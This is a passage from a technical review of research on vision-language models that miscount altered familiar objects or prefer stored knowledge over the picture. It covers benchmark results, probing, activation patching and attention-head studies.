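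In *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more than counting. Their 300 pairs of pictures are divided equally among unusual counts, unusual relations (such as mice hunting cats) and unusual properties (such as a blue banana). They asked the same question about both pictures in each pair, once in yes-or-no form and once with four options. The yes-or-no questions mention both possibilities, as in "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?"

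The eight models averaged 75.24 per cent on the unusual pictures with yes-or-no questions and 66.90 per cent with four options. These scores are 16.39 and 25.20 points lower than the models' averages on the ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues also found that, for counting, an average of about 63 per cent of the wrong answers with four options matched common sense, again well above the third expected by chance.

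The models differed widely on the counting questions:

| Model | Yes or no, ordinary | Yes or no, altered | Four options, ordinary | Four options, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 96% | 80% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 76% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 61% | 90% | 48% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did not lose accuracy on the altered counts in the yes-or-no form. However, "no" is the correct answer for every altered picture, so a model that tends to answer "no" would also show a small drop or even a gain. As with VI-Probe, the sum of the two scores is more informative, because a model that ignores the alteration can reach at most 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 183 and GPT-5.4 reaches 158, so both respond to the altered counts, Gemini much more reliably.

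Some questions in *CDH-Bench* are less neutral than those in VLMBias. One asks "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" even when the hands are normal. This wording could help a model with the altered picture and mislead it about the ordinary one. Alzahrani and colleagues also criticise the set for including ambiguous images. For example, one question asks whether a piece of foam is light or dense, which is hard to judge from a picture.

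### Results for models released in 2026

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 to their test, and it scored 30.72 per cent overall. It counted correctly for 84.72 per cent of the altered chess positions, but only 4.76 per cent of the animals. The overall figure may be slightly off, because GPT-5's scores for game boards and patterned grids are identical, and so are Grok-4's, which looks like a copying error.

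Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have improved a good deal on this. *SABRE* reports that it scored 60.3 per cent on VLMBias, counting and yes-or-no questions combined. The five models that Vo and colleagues first tested averaged 17.05 per cent on the counting questions and 25.11 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, so their combined average could not exceed 25.11 per cent. But on the three older benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82.3, 90.0 and 70.3 per cent, almost the same as the best models in Vo and colleagues' list. Scores on those benchmarks may have reached a limit set by their more debatable questions.

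The same researchers also built a test that includes 100 counting questions about altered objects, such as a chair with five legs. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly. These scores are a poor measure of how often the models fail in general, because the researchers kept only images that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. But the failures do carry over to other models, since the five that played no part in the selection scored no higher than 20 per cent. The images' artificial origin does not seem to be the cause, because Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6 right out of 20 edited photographs chosen in the same way.

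*CounterCount* covers the newest models with results on an unselected set. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 (64.6 per cent) and Qwen3.8 (62.1 per cent), did better on the altered pictures than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice a change such as an extra leg.

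Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these results, and the instructions in *SABRE* allowed only a very short answer. Many people use such models with reasoning on, so the scores may not reflect ordinary use. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no separate results on altered familiar subjects for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

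## Visual evidence that is encoded but does not reach the answer

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, either the vision encoder lost the fifth leg or it recorded the leg but this did not affect the answer. To find out which, researchers examine the model's internal states, mostly with two methods.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those states. For example, if a probe given only the encoder's vectors can sort new pictures of dogs into four-legged and five-legged ones, the vectors contain information about the number of legs.

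Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on an image of a four-legged dog, replaces one state with the corresponding state from a run on an image of a five-legged dog, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to answer "five".

A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, because two kinds of picture can produce different internal states without any later layer responding to the difference. Where researchers have tried both methods, patching is stronger evidence because it tests for an effect on the answer.

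### A probe for the fifth leg

Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model with a 400-million-parameter encoder and a 500-million-parameter language model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. At each of three stages of processing, they averaged the vectors into one and trained a probe to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals, using 5,598 pictures for training and 696 for testing. They did the same with drawings of four or five rectangles.

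| | Animals, whole picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projection | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the decoder's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals, so nearly all the correct answers behind its score of 49.71 per cent were for four-legged ones. The encoder's output still differed enough between the two groups for a simple classifier to be right 19 times out of 20.

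The comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled examples and chose between only two options. The model had no special training for the task and could answer with any number.

Another possibility is that the probe detected signs of editing rather than legs. The image generator added the fifth leg to a finished picture, a step the four-legged animals did not need. If this slightly changed the picture's texture or sharpness, a probe could learn to recognise edited pictures without any information about legs. Cropping to the legs does not rule this out, because the crop still contains the edit.

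The rectangles partly answer this objection. A computer program drew them, so they contain no traces of editing, and the probe still distinguished four from five with 99.42 per cent accuracy. The encoder can therefore preserve a difference between four and five simple objects. But the result does not show what the probe used for the animals. A fifth rectangle may also increase the total area covered, which a probe could detect without counting. A more direct control would have the generator redraw part of each four-legged animal without adding a leg.

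The model was right for only 65.52 per cent of the rectangle images, although pictures have no usual number of rectangles for it to have learned. It therefore failed to use information that the probe could read, even when there was nothing to recall. Recall may explain why the model almost always answered "four" for animals, but it probably does not explain the whole gap in accuracy between the probe and the model.

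Vo and colleagues interpret the fall from 95.26 to 89.08 per cent as the language model pushing the states towards the remembered answer. But the fall is small, and there is almost no fall for the cropped pictures by the last layer. Even at 89 per cent, most of the information is still there when the model answers "four". The probe averaged over positions, so that information may have stayed in the image tokens and never reached the last position.

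### Following the count through the decoder

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, probed the last position itself. They studied the open models Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.6, with 7 billion. They trained a separate probe for each decoder layer to read a count from one to nine.

They trained the probes on ordinary photographs from a counting data set, using only those for which the model had given the correct count (19,753 for the smaller Qwen model). The training set included no VLMBias pictures, so the probes could not have learned to link traces of editing in those pictures with a particular number.

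Zhou and colleagues then applied the probes to altered pictures from VLMBias for which the Qwen models had given the usual count. In 49.8 per cent of these failures for the smaller model and 62.5 per cent for the larger one, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half. In later layers, the usual count became more probable. The researchers counted only layers whose probes were more than 90 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs.

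These shares could be too high. A picture qualifies if a probe gives the true count a probability above one half at any of several layers. The true count usually differs from the normal count by only one, so an unreliable probe would sometimes favour it by chance. It would help to know how often the probes favoured three legs for a five-legged dog, since three is as close to the normal four as five is.

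The next step used 197 matched pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one altered, with the same question asked about both. The pairs cover the familiar subjects in VLMBias but not the optical illusions, whose questions do not ask for a number. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the altered picture.

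To see when the alteration begins to matter, the researchers compared two changes within each pair:

- The internal change is u = s(altered) − s(ordinary), where s is a probe's score for the true count of the altered picture minus its score for the usual count.
- The output change is M = t(altered) − t(ordinary), where t is the same difference in the model's own final scores.

If the model uses what a probe reads at some layer, pairs with a large u should also have a large M. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a slope, β, the change in output associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in u. For the smaller Qwen model, whose layers run from 0 to 35, β was 0.123 for layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 for layers 24 to 35. In the other two models, the link also became strong only in later layers, starting about 59 per cent of the way through the larger Qwen model and 77 per cent of the way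 through LLaVA.

The informative layers are those from about 16 to 23, where the probes had started to work but their readings were still only weakly linked to the model's output. Weak links in earlier layers mean little because the probes were not yet accurate there. A strong link at the last layer is unavoidable because the model computes its scores from that layer's state.

### Patching the answer position

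A correlation does not show that a state affects the answer, so Zhou and colleagues also used patching, though only on the smaller Qwen model. They ran the model on the ordinary picture, replaced one layer's state at the last position with the corresponding state from the altered picture, and ran the remaining layers. They repeated this for each layer and measured how far the model's scores moved towards the true count.

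In layers 4 to 10 the swap had almost no effect. A small effect appeared at around layers 21 to 23, and at layer 27 it more than tripled. The researchers then patched at three points within that layer and its neighbours:

| Layer | Start of the layer | After attention | End of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.067 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| 28 | 0.223 | 0.231 | 0.232 |

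The attention step of layer 27 accounts for nearly all of the jump. Because attention moves information between positions, much of the evidence about the alteration apparently reaches the answer position at this step.

In the middle layers, the probes could often recover the true count at this position, yet copying the whole state into the other run hardly changed the output. The later layers of the patched run could still use the image tokens of the ordinary picture, which may have cancelled the effect of the swap. The experiment therefore shows that the middle states cannot change the answer alone, but they may still contribute to it.

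The effects are also small in absolute terms. After the last layer, the swap moved the scores by 0.301. Patching at that point exactly reproduces the scores for the altered picture, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole alteration. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If a model favoured "four" over "five" by 100 to 1, adding a fifth leg would lower this to about 74 to 1. Some evidence of the leg reaches the output, but far too little to change most answers.

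It is less clear that the late arrival causes the mistake. The model failed on nearly all the altered pictures, so there is no comparison with altered pictures on which it counted correctly. The evidence might also arrive at layer 27 when the model counts correctly, only more strongly.

### Training the decoder on altered pictures

Zhou and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model further on VLMBias, updating only its language model. The model had to identify the subject and describe the visual cues before answering, and the training rewarded it mainly for a correct final answer. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6 to 65.2 per cent.

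The researchers then moved trained layers into the original model to see which ones mattered. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3 per cent. When they replaced a block of layers at the end and gradually enlarged it, the largest gain came when the block reached the last 14 to 20 layers. Mixing layers from two versions of a model can disrupt it in other ways, so they treat these results as a rough guide.

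The model improved without any change to its encoder, which suggests that the encoder's output already contained what the decoder needed. But the training pictures were the VLMBias pairs, about 310 images in 30 slightly different copies each, and Zhou and colleagues describe no separate test pictures. The model may have learned the right answers for particular images, perhaps even from traces of editing. Its score of 65.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it learned to count the legs of an animal it had not seen before.

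### Errors about colour, material and shape

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many errors occur even though the model has encoded the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters, simple questions, such as what colour a traffic light is, about 6,074 ordinary photographs.

The probe is based on the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final word-scoring step to states from earlier layers. For each image token that covers the traffic light, the probe ranks every word in the vocabulary. If "red" ranks above the other colours, this counts as evidence that the token represents red. A small classifier combines these rankings across the layers. The image tokens come before the question in the sequence, so the question's wording cannot affect them.

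Veikherman and colleagues counted the evidence as encoded if they could detect both the object and its correct attribute. By this measure, 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's occurred even though the evidence was encoded.

Because the probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object in each picture:

share encoded ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds no evidence) ÷ (the same share after adding noise)

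Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 15 of 100 errors, and in 60 of 100 once noise is added to the object. If the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as it does in the noisy pictures, then at most 15/60, or 25 per cent, of the errors lacked the evidence, and at least 75 per cent had it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

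This argument relies on an assumption that may not always hold. A token that represents a banana may favour "yellow" because bananas are usually yellow, whether or not the encoder preserved the colour. The probe would then seem to find colour information even if the encoder had lost it. This would be a serious problem for objects in unexpected colours, such as a blue banana, but the study used only ordinary photographs.

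Veikherman and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by increasing the attention from the question's words to the object, multiplying its weight by about seven before rescaling. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of those where it had not. The difference supports the idea that the probe detects something useful. Still, about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained, so increasing attention to the object was usually not enough to correct them.

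The method does not yet cover counting or comparison. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a question such as which of two cars is larger depends on a relation between two regions, while their probe tests for single concepts in one region. Comparing the sizes of the two central circles in the Ebbinghaus figure also depends on such a relation.

### Things that have no name

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies visual comparison. A model must match a marked item in one picture to one of four items in another. Some items have common names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity's face, while others do not, such as a joint in a bicycle frame, an invented squiggle or a stranger's face.

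Shahgir and colleagues did not train a classifier to read the internal states. They simply measured which of the four items had states most similar to those of the marked one. This avoids the risk that a probe learns the task by itself, although they report the best layer for each model, which makes the results look slightly better. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, where guessing would give 25 per cent:

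| Items to match | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Internal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points on objects | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points on objects | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers' faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

For squiggles, the model's internal states indicated the correct match far more often than its answers did, and reasoning in text made the answers worse. Shahgir and colleagues argue that models turn what they see into words instead of comparing it visually. The model can match a star by looking for the other star, but when a shape has no name, it produces a vague or false description and reasons from that.

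Their logit lens results fit this account. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the hidden state for part of a star decoded first to unrelated words, then to "triangle" and "pointed", and by about layer 34 to "star". The hidden state for a squiggle decoded to "legs".

The table alone is not enough to show that names are the reason, because squiggles also resemble each other more than stars and circles do. And for faces, the gap between internal similarity and the best answer was almost the same for strangers (8.4 points) as for celebrities (7.6).

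A training experiment deals with this better because the shapes stay the same. Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, using single pictures and no matching tasks. Its accuracy at matching the squiggles rose from 29.0 per cent to 86.0 per cent with the names of everyday objects, 70.2 per cent with people's names and 62.8 per cent with random strings. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters also improved, from 30.5 per cent to between 41.0 and 65.1 per cent, but random strings helped it most.

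Names were not necessary for matching shapes. After training on 1,000 matching tasks with squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B matched new squiggles of the same complexity with 98.7 per cent accuracy. It also matched mazes, which were not in its training, with accuracy ranging from 99.4 per cent for simple mazes to 62.8 per cent for the most complex. Before training, its accuracy on mazes was 24 to 37 per cent. Unlike the test after training on VLMBias, this one used new pictures, so the model must have learned something general about comparing shapes.

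A name helps in these matching tasks because it leads to the right answer, whereas the familiar name of an altered illusion leads to the wrong one. Both results could therefore occur because models name what is in the image instead of making the comparison, although Shahgir and colleagues did not test altered illusions.

### Blurring the part that matters

Another test is to remove visual evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities do not change. Zhang called a case insensitive if the divergence was below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of cases were insensitive.

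Zhang then trained probes on the vision encoders of all six models, using 83 pictures to which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. The probes distinguished blurred from clean versions with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the models' most probable word changed for only 2 to 11 per cent of the pictures. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points between what the encoder represents and what the language model uses.

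That gap is hard to interpret. A probe that had learned nothing would still be right half the time, so a model that changed 6 per cent of its answers would still show a gap of 0.44. More importantly, the probes detected the blur, not the answer. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, in which case the encoder should register the blur and the answer should stay the same.

Many of the unchanged answers were correct, so insensitivity to blur is not itself an error, though it is sometimes a warning sign. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 10.5 per cent of the cases where it was least sensitive to blur and in none where it was most sensitive. On another, about basic visual features, it was wrong in 15 per cent of the least sensitive cases and 25 per cent of the most sensitive.

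Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they blurred whole pictures in seven steps. On RePOPE, which also asks whether objects are present, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent at the strongest blur, yet the answers that never changed under blurring were 93.3 per cent accurate. They take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that do not depend on visual detail. But a model that answered "no" whenever it could not make out an object would produce much the same numbers, because it would keep its correct "no" answers and lose its correct "yes" answers.

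### How much does the encoder lose?

In these studies, models leave some readable information unused, but how much is missing from the start varies widely. The probe for legs failed on only about 5 per cent of pictures. Using their lower bound, Veikherman and colleagues attribute up to 39 per cent of Qwen's errors to missing evidence. For strangers' faces, Shahgir and colleagues could not identify the match from the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B in 26 per cent of cases, or from those of Gemma 3 12B in 58 per cent.

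Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks, since a fifth leg changes a picture more than a slightly different nose does. The methods also contribute, because a trained probe can overstate what the encoder captures by using a cue unrelated to the question, while a similarity test can miss information that is there in another form. The position probed matters too. Zhou and colleagues could not read the true count at the last position, but the encoder may have preserved it in image tokens that they did not probe.

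These experiments studied legs, colours, faces and squiggles, and none tested whether a model encodes the sizes or lengths in an altered illusion. They still make it plausible that a model encodes the difference between circles of 140 and 100 pixels but answers "the same size".

All the models were also small and open, because probing and patching require access to a model's internal states. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and patching was done on only one model, which had 3 billion. Larger models may use more of what they encode. For squiggles, the gap between internal similarity and the best answer shrank from 45.2 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to 29.0 in the 8-billion-parameter version. But in InternVL3.5, another open family, the gap for unnamed points stayed at about 17 from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters.

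The evidence for GPT-5 is only indirect. In VI-Probe, it recognised most of the unequal circles as unequal when there were no rings, so it must encode such differences at least in plain pictures. Only OpenAI could check whether its encoder still preserves them when the rings are present.

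## When the image prevails over stored knowledge

With colours, models usually rely on the image instead of stored knowledge. If a researcher recolours a strawberry blue and asks what colour it is, most models answer "blue". Many also answer "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are, although they answer "red" when the picture has not been recoloured.

### Blue strawberries and giant flies

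In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,904 pictures called Visual CounterFact to study this. For the colour task, they chose 575 objects with a well-known colour, found a picture of each on a white background and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. They picked each new colour at random from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT rated least likely when asked what colour the object is.

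Each altered picture in the size task shows two objects side by side on a dashed line, with the normally smaller one at 250 pixels and the other at 80. A fly can be three times as wide as a strawberry. There are 877 of these pictures, and every altered picture in the set has a normal counterpart.

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" These are the shares of correct answers for colour:

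| Model | "This", normal | "This", recoloured | "Most", normal | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.09% | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.22% | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78% | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |

When the question was about "this" strawberry, recolouring lowered the models' accuracy by at most about four points. Their accuracies on the normal and recoloured pictures add up to between 163 and 170, far above the 100 that a model could reach if it ignored the change. Most of their errors were about shade, such as answering gold instead of orange, so even some of the wrong answers followed the picture.

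Recolouring the picture lowered accuracy by 40 to 46 points on questions about most strawberries, even though the picture should have made no difference to the answer. The size task gave similar results. The models were right about the altered picture 82 to 94 per cent of the time, but on questions about sizes in general, the altered picture reduced LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy to 32.16 per cent and Qwen2-VL's to 23.15 per cent.

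### How the answer changes between layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of each answer across the model's layers. When LLaVA-NeXT was shown a blue strawberry and asked what color most strawberries are, "red" became more probable in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. The researchers conclude that models begin with stored knowledge and shift to the image in the middle-to-late layers.

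This description fits LLaVA-NeXT better than Qwen2-VL or Janus-Pro. The lead switched between the pictured colour and the stored one at least once for 58 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's recoloured pictures, compared with 25 per cent of Qwen2-VL's and 11 per cent of Janus-Pro's. In Janus-Pro, the lead passed from the pictured colour to the stored one somewhat more often than the reverse.

The researchers then tried to control which answer the models gave. For each recoloured picture, they subtracted the model's internal state under the "most" question from its state under the "this" question, and averaged the differences. Adding this average, called a steering vector, in a few middle or late layers changed 89.9 to 94.0 per cent of answers from the stored colour to the pictured one. Subtracting it changed only 46.3 to 57.2 per cent the other way. For size, the figures were 66.9 to 85.5 per cent for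 adding and 27.6 to 52.4 per cent for subtracting.

The vector is the difference between two questions, so adding it is rather like asking about "this" strawberry with more emphasis. In LLaVA-NeXT, adding the vector raised the share of attention on the image by up to 40 percentage points, while changing the question raised it by 13.

### The heads that stored answers depend on

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the individual attention heads involved, using 467 of the recoloured pictures and five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. When they asked "What color is this strawberry here?" or showed a normal picture, the models were right 86 to 96 per cent of the time. When they showed a recoloured strawberry and asked "What color is a strawberry usually?", accuracy was only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent.

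The researchers then applied activation patching at the last position, using the same picture with both questions. They copied one head's output from the run with one question into the run with the other. If Δ is the score of the stored colour minus the score of the pictured colour, the effect of the copy is:

R = (Δ(patched) − Δ(target)) ÷ (Δ(source) − Δ(target))

The source run supplies the copied output, and the target run receives it. In an invented example, "red" scores 4 points higher than "blue" under the "usually" question and 6 points lower under the "here" question. If copying one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run reduces red's lead to 1, R is (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3. Copying that head's output alone therefore moves the score difference 30 per cent of the way from its "usually" value to its "here" value.

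For most heads, R was close to zero. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent stood out clearly, mostly in the second half of the network. This figure combines promoting heads, which move the answer towards the source run, with suppressing heads, which move it away. The promoting heads alone make up 1.6 to 3.8 per cent. Lietzow and colleagues disabled all of them at once by setting their outputs at the last position to zero:

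| Model | "Usually" question correct, recoloured | Pictures used for the heads | Promoting heads | Stored answers that changed | Picture-based answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
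| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Most of the correct answers to the "usually" question changed to the pictured colour, while answers to the "here" question hardly changed. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models report the picture by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge. Models differ in how much they depend on a single head. In PaliGemma 3B, disabling one head changed 58.7 per cent of the stored answers, but in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, disabling any one head changed at most 9.4 per cent.

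Copying the whole state at the last position gave a consistent result. States from the "here" run could change half of the answers in the "usually" run 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse swap could. Differences in method may explain the apparent contradiction with Golovanevsky and colleagues, who saw the stored colour lead first. The logit lens shows which word is ahead at a given layer, while patching shows whether later layers undo a change made there. Lietzow and colleagues also left out the pictures for which the pictured colour won under the "usually" question, and these are the cases in which "blue" would overtake "red".

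The results could also mean that the heads pass on the request for the usual colour rather than the colour itself. The two runs differ only in the question, so the method finds heads that respond to the question. Without the request for the usual colour, the model has only a picture of a blue strawberry and a question about a strawberry's colour, so "blue" is a reasonable answer. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the model handles the two questions, and suggest an experiment that varies the question and the picture together.

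In one check, the question stayed fixed while the picture switched between the normal and recoloured versions. Disabling the promoting heads found this way changed 1.8 to 40.6 per cent of the picture-based answers, still well below 68 to 96 per cent. But in the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, disabling these heads affected picture-based answers more than stored ones. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, it changed 40.6 per cent of the picture-based answers and 1.4 per cent of the stored ones.

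The method researchers use to choose the heads therefore partly determines which answers get worse. But neither method found a small set of heads that most picture-based answers depended on, perhaps because information about the colour can reach the answer through many heads.

### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads they found into two kinds. One kind, routing heads, tends to come earlier and affects what information reaches the last position. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads put on average 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, they attend mostly to the image for both questions, so the difference must lie in what they copy from it.

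Writing heads in the late layers directly raise or lower the scores of colour words. To find them, the researchers took the difference between a head's outputs for the two questions and converted it into word scores. For a few late heads, the pictured colour was among the 20 highest-scoring words in more than 80 per cent of cases. The colour almost never ranked that high for most of the other heads, although many of those still affected the answer.

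These rates are for the pictured colour, so they show that a writing head favours "blue" more for the "here" question than for the "usually" question, but not that it supplies "red". The head may help the stored answer mainly by adding less support for "blue".

### The same heads in other pictures

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of conflicts by having models complete sentences. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. With the picture, it gave "sun" 26 per cent and "moon" 17 per cent. The stored word scored higher than the pictured one for only 27 per cent of more than 430 such pictures with LLaVA-NeXT, and 24 per cent with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The picture can therefore prevail over stored knowledge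 about things other than colour, even when the text does not ask about the picture.

In each model, Ortu and colleagues selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured the pictured word and the 20 that most favoured the stored word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the first group put about 60 per cent of its attention on the image and the second just under 30 per cent. The researchers then reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text. After this change, the stored word prevailed in up to 74 per cent of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 83 per cent for Gemma 3. Changing 100 random heads in the same way had almost no effect.

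At the highest settings of the intervention, the attention weights from the first group of heads to the image become negative, so these heads subtract visual information they would normally add. This is a stronger change than switching off their access to the image. The experiment shows that these heads can change the answer, but it may overstate how much they normally contribute.

Ortu and colleagues repeated the selection with the colour pictures from Visual CounterFact. Of the 20 heads that favoured the picture, 13 were the same as before in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3. Of the 20 that favoured stored knowledge, 10 were the same. Two random sets of 20 heads would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is substantial.

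Lietzow and colleagues found an even larger overlap when they repeated their own analysis on pictures from WHOOPS!, the collection of odd scenes that Ortu and colleagues had used. Across the five models, they again identified 66 of the 74 promoting heads. Disabling the heads selected on these pictures changed 38.1 to 59.3 per cent of stored answers and 3.7 to 14.3 per cent of picture-based ones. The samples were small, with 17 to 33 pictures per model.

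Ortu and colleagues also stopped the picture-favouring heads from attending to the image in a test of whether an object is present. Accuracy stayed at 87 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT and 84 per cent for Gemma 3. They conclude that the models use these heads specifically for conflicts between picture and knowledge, but the test may instead be easy enough for other heads to take over. Neither group looked for these heads using images with altered counts or illusions.

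### When the stored colour still wins

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied the cases most like the illusion errors, in which a model is asked about the picture but answers from stored knowledge. They showed pictures of 493 recoloured objects to ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and asked questions such as "What color is the banana?"

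The pictured colour had a higher final score than the stored one in 58 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The lowest figure, for InternVL2 with 8 billion parameters, probably understates how often the model answered correctly, since its accuracy was 83.6 per cent on 293 of the same objects in a later experiment. InternVL2 with 26 billion parameters favoured the pictured colour in 87 per cent of cases.

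The errors do not seem to come from poor vision. Probes could read the pictured colour from early layers, with about equal confidence whether the model later favoured "blue" or "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that a model's success rate depends on how far the pictured colour leads at the final layer, not on how strongly the model encodes the change. The link to the final-layer lead is true almost by definition, because they counted a success whenever the pictured colour was ahead at that layer.

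Their patching results also need careful interpretation. Replacing the states at every position with those from the normal picture changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the pictured colour to the stored one. This is expected, because the remaining layers then receive the same input as they would from a normal picture.

Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the last position switched at most 1 per cent of answers from the pictured colour to the stored one. At the layers tested, later layers could still get the colour from the image tokens. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that evidence about an altered count reaches the answer position late. Models can therefore fail to use evidence they have about colours, as they do with counts, though usually less often.

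### Why colours differ from counts and illusions

The contrast appears even within a single model. Qwen2.5-VL 3B named the pictured colour for at least 86 per cent of the recoloured objects in Lietzow and colleagues' test, but counted correctly in only 6 of 197 altered pictures in Zhou and colleagues' test.

In tests with colours, models give the stored colour far more often when the question is about most strawberries. But wording cannot explain the contrast between the leg-counting and colour results, because the typical error in each case goes against the question's wording. Vo and colleagues told models to count the legs of "this animal" and mostly got the stored number, while Golovanevsky and colleagues asked about most strawberries and mostly got the pictured colour.

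Smaller changes in wording matter less. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried eight versions of the colour question on three models, the winning colour was the same as with the original wording in 93.9 per cent of cases. None of these studies showed models a five-legged dog and asked how many legs dogs usually have. An answer of "five" would show that the image also prevails for counts when the question is about general knowledge.

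Case selection by Lietzow and colleagues does not explain the contrast either, because their accuracy figures cover all 467 pictures. Only for the experiments on heads did they limit the set to pictures for which a model answered both questions as asked, giving the pictured colour for "here" and the stored one for "usually".

This excludes every case in which a model answered a question about the picture from stored knowledge, which is the error models make with altered illusions. The heads a model needs to recall a colour on request may differ from those that make it recall an answer when asked about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues have not tested whether they do.

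A more promising explanation is that identifying a colour requires noticing one conspicuous property, while counting and comparing take several steps. Almost every patch of a recoloured strawberry is blue, so the answer is present in many image tokens. A fifth leg covers only a few patches, and the model has to distinguish it from the other four and count all five.

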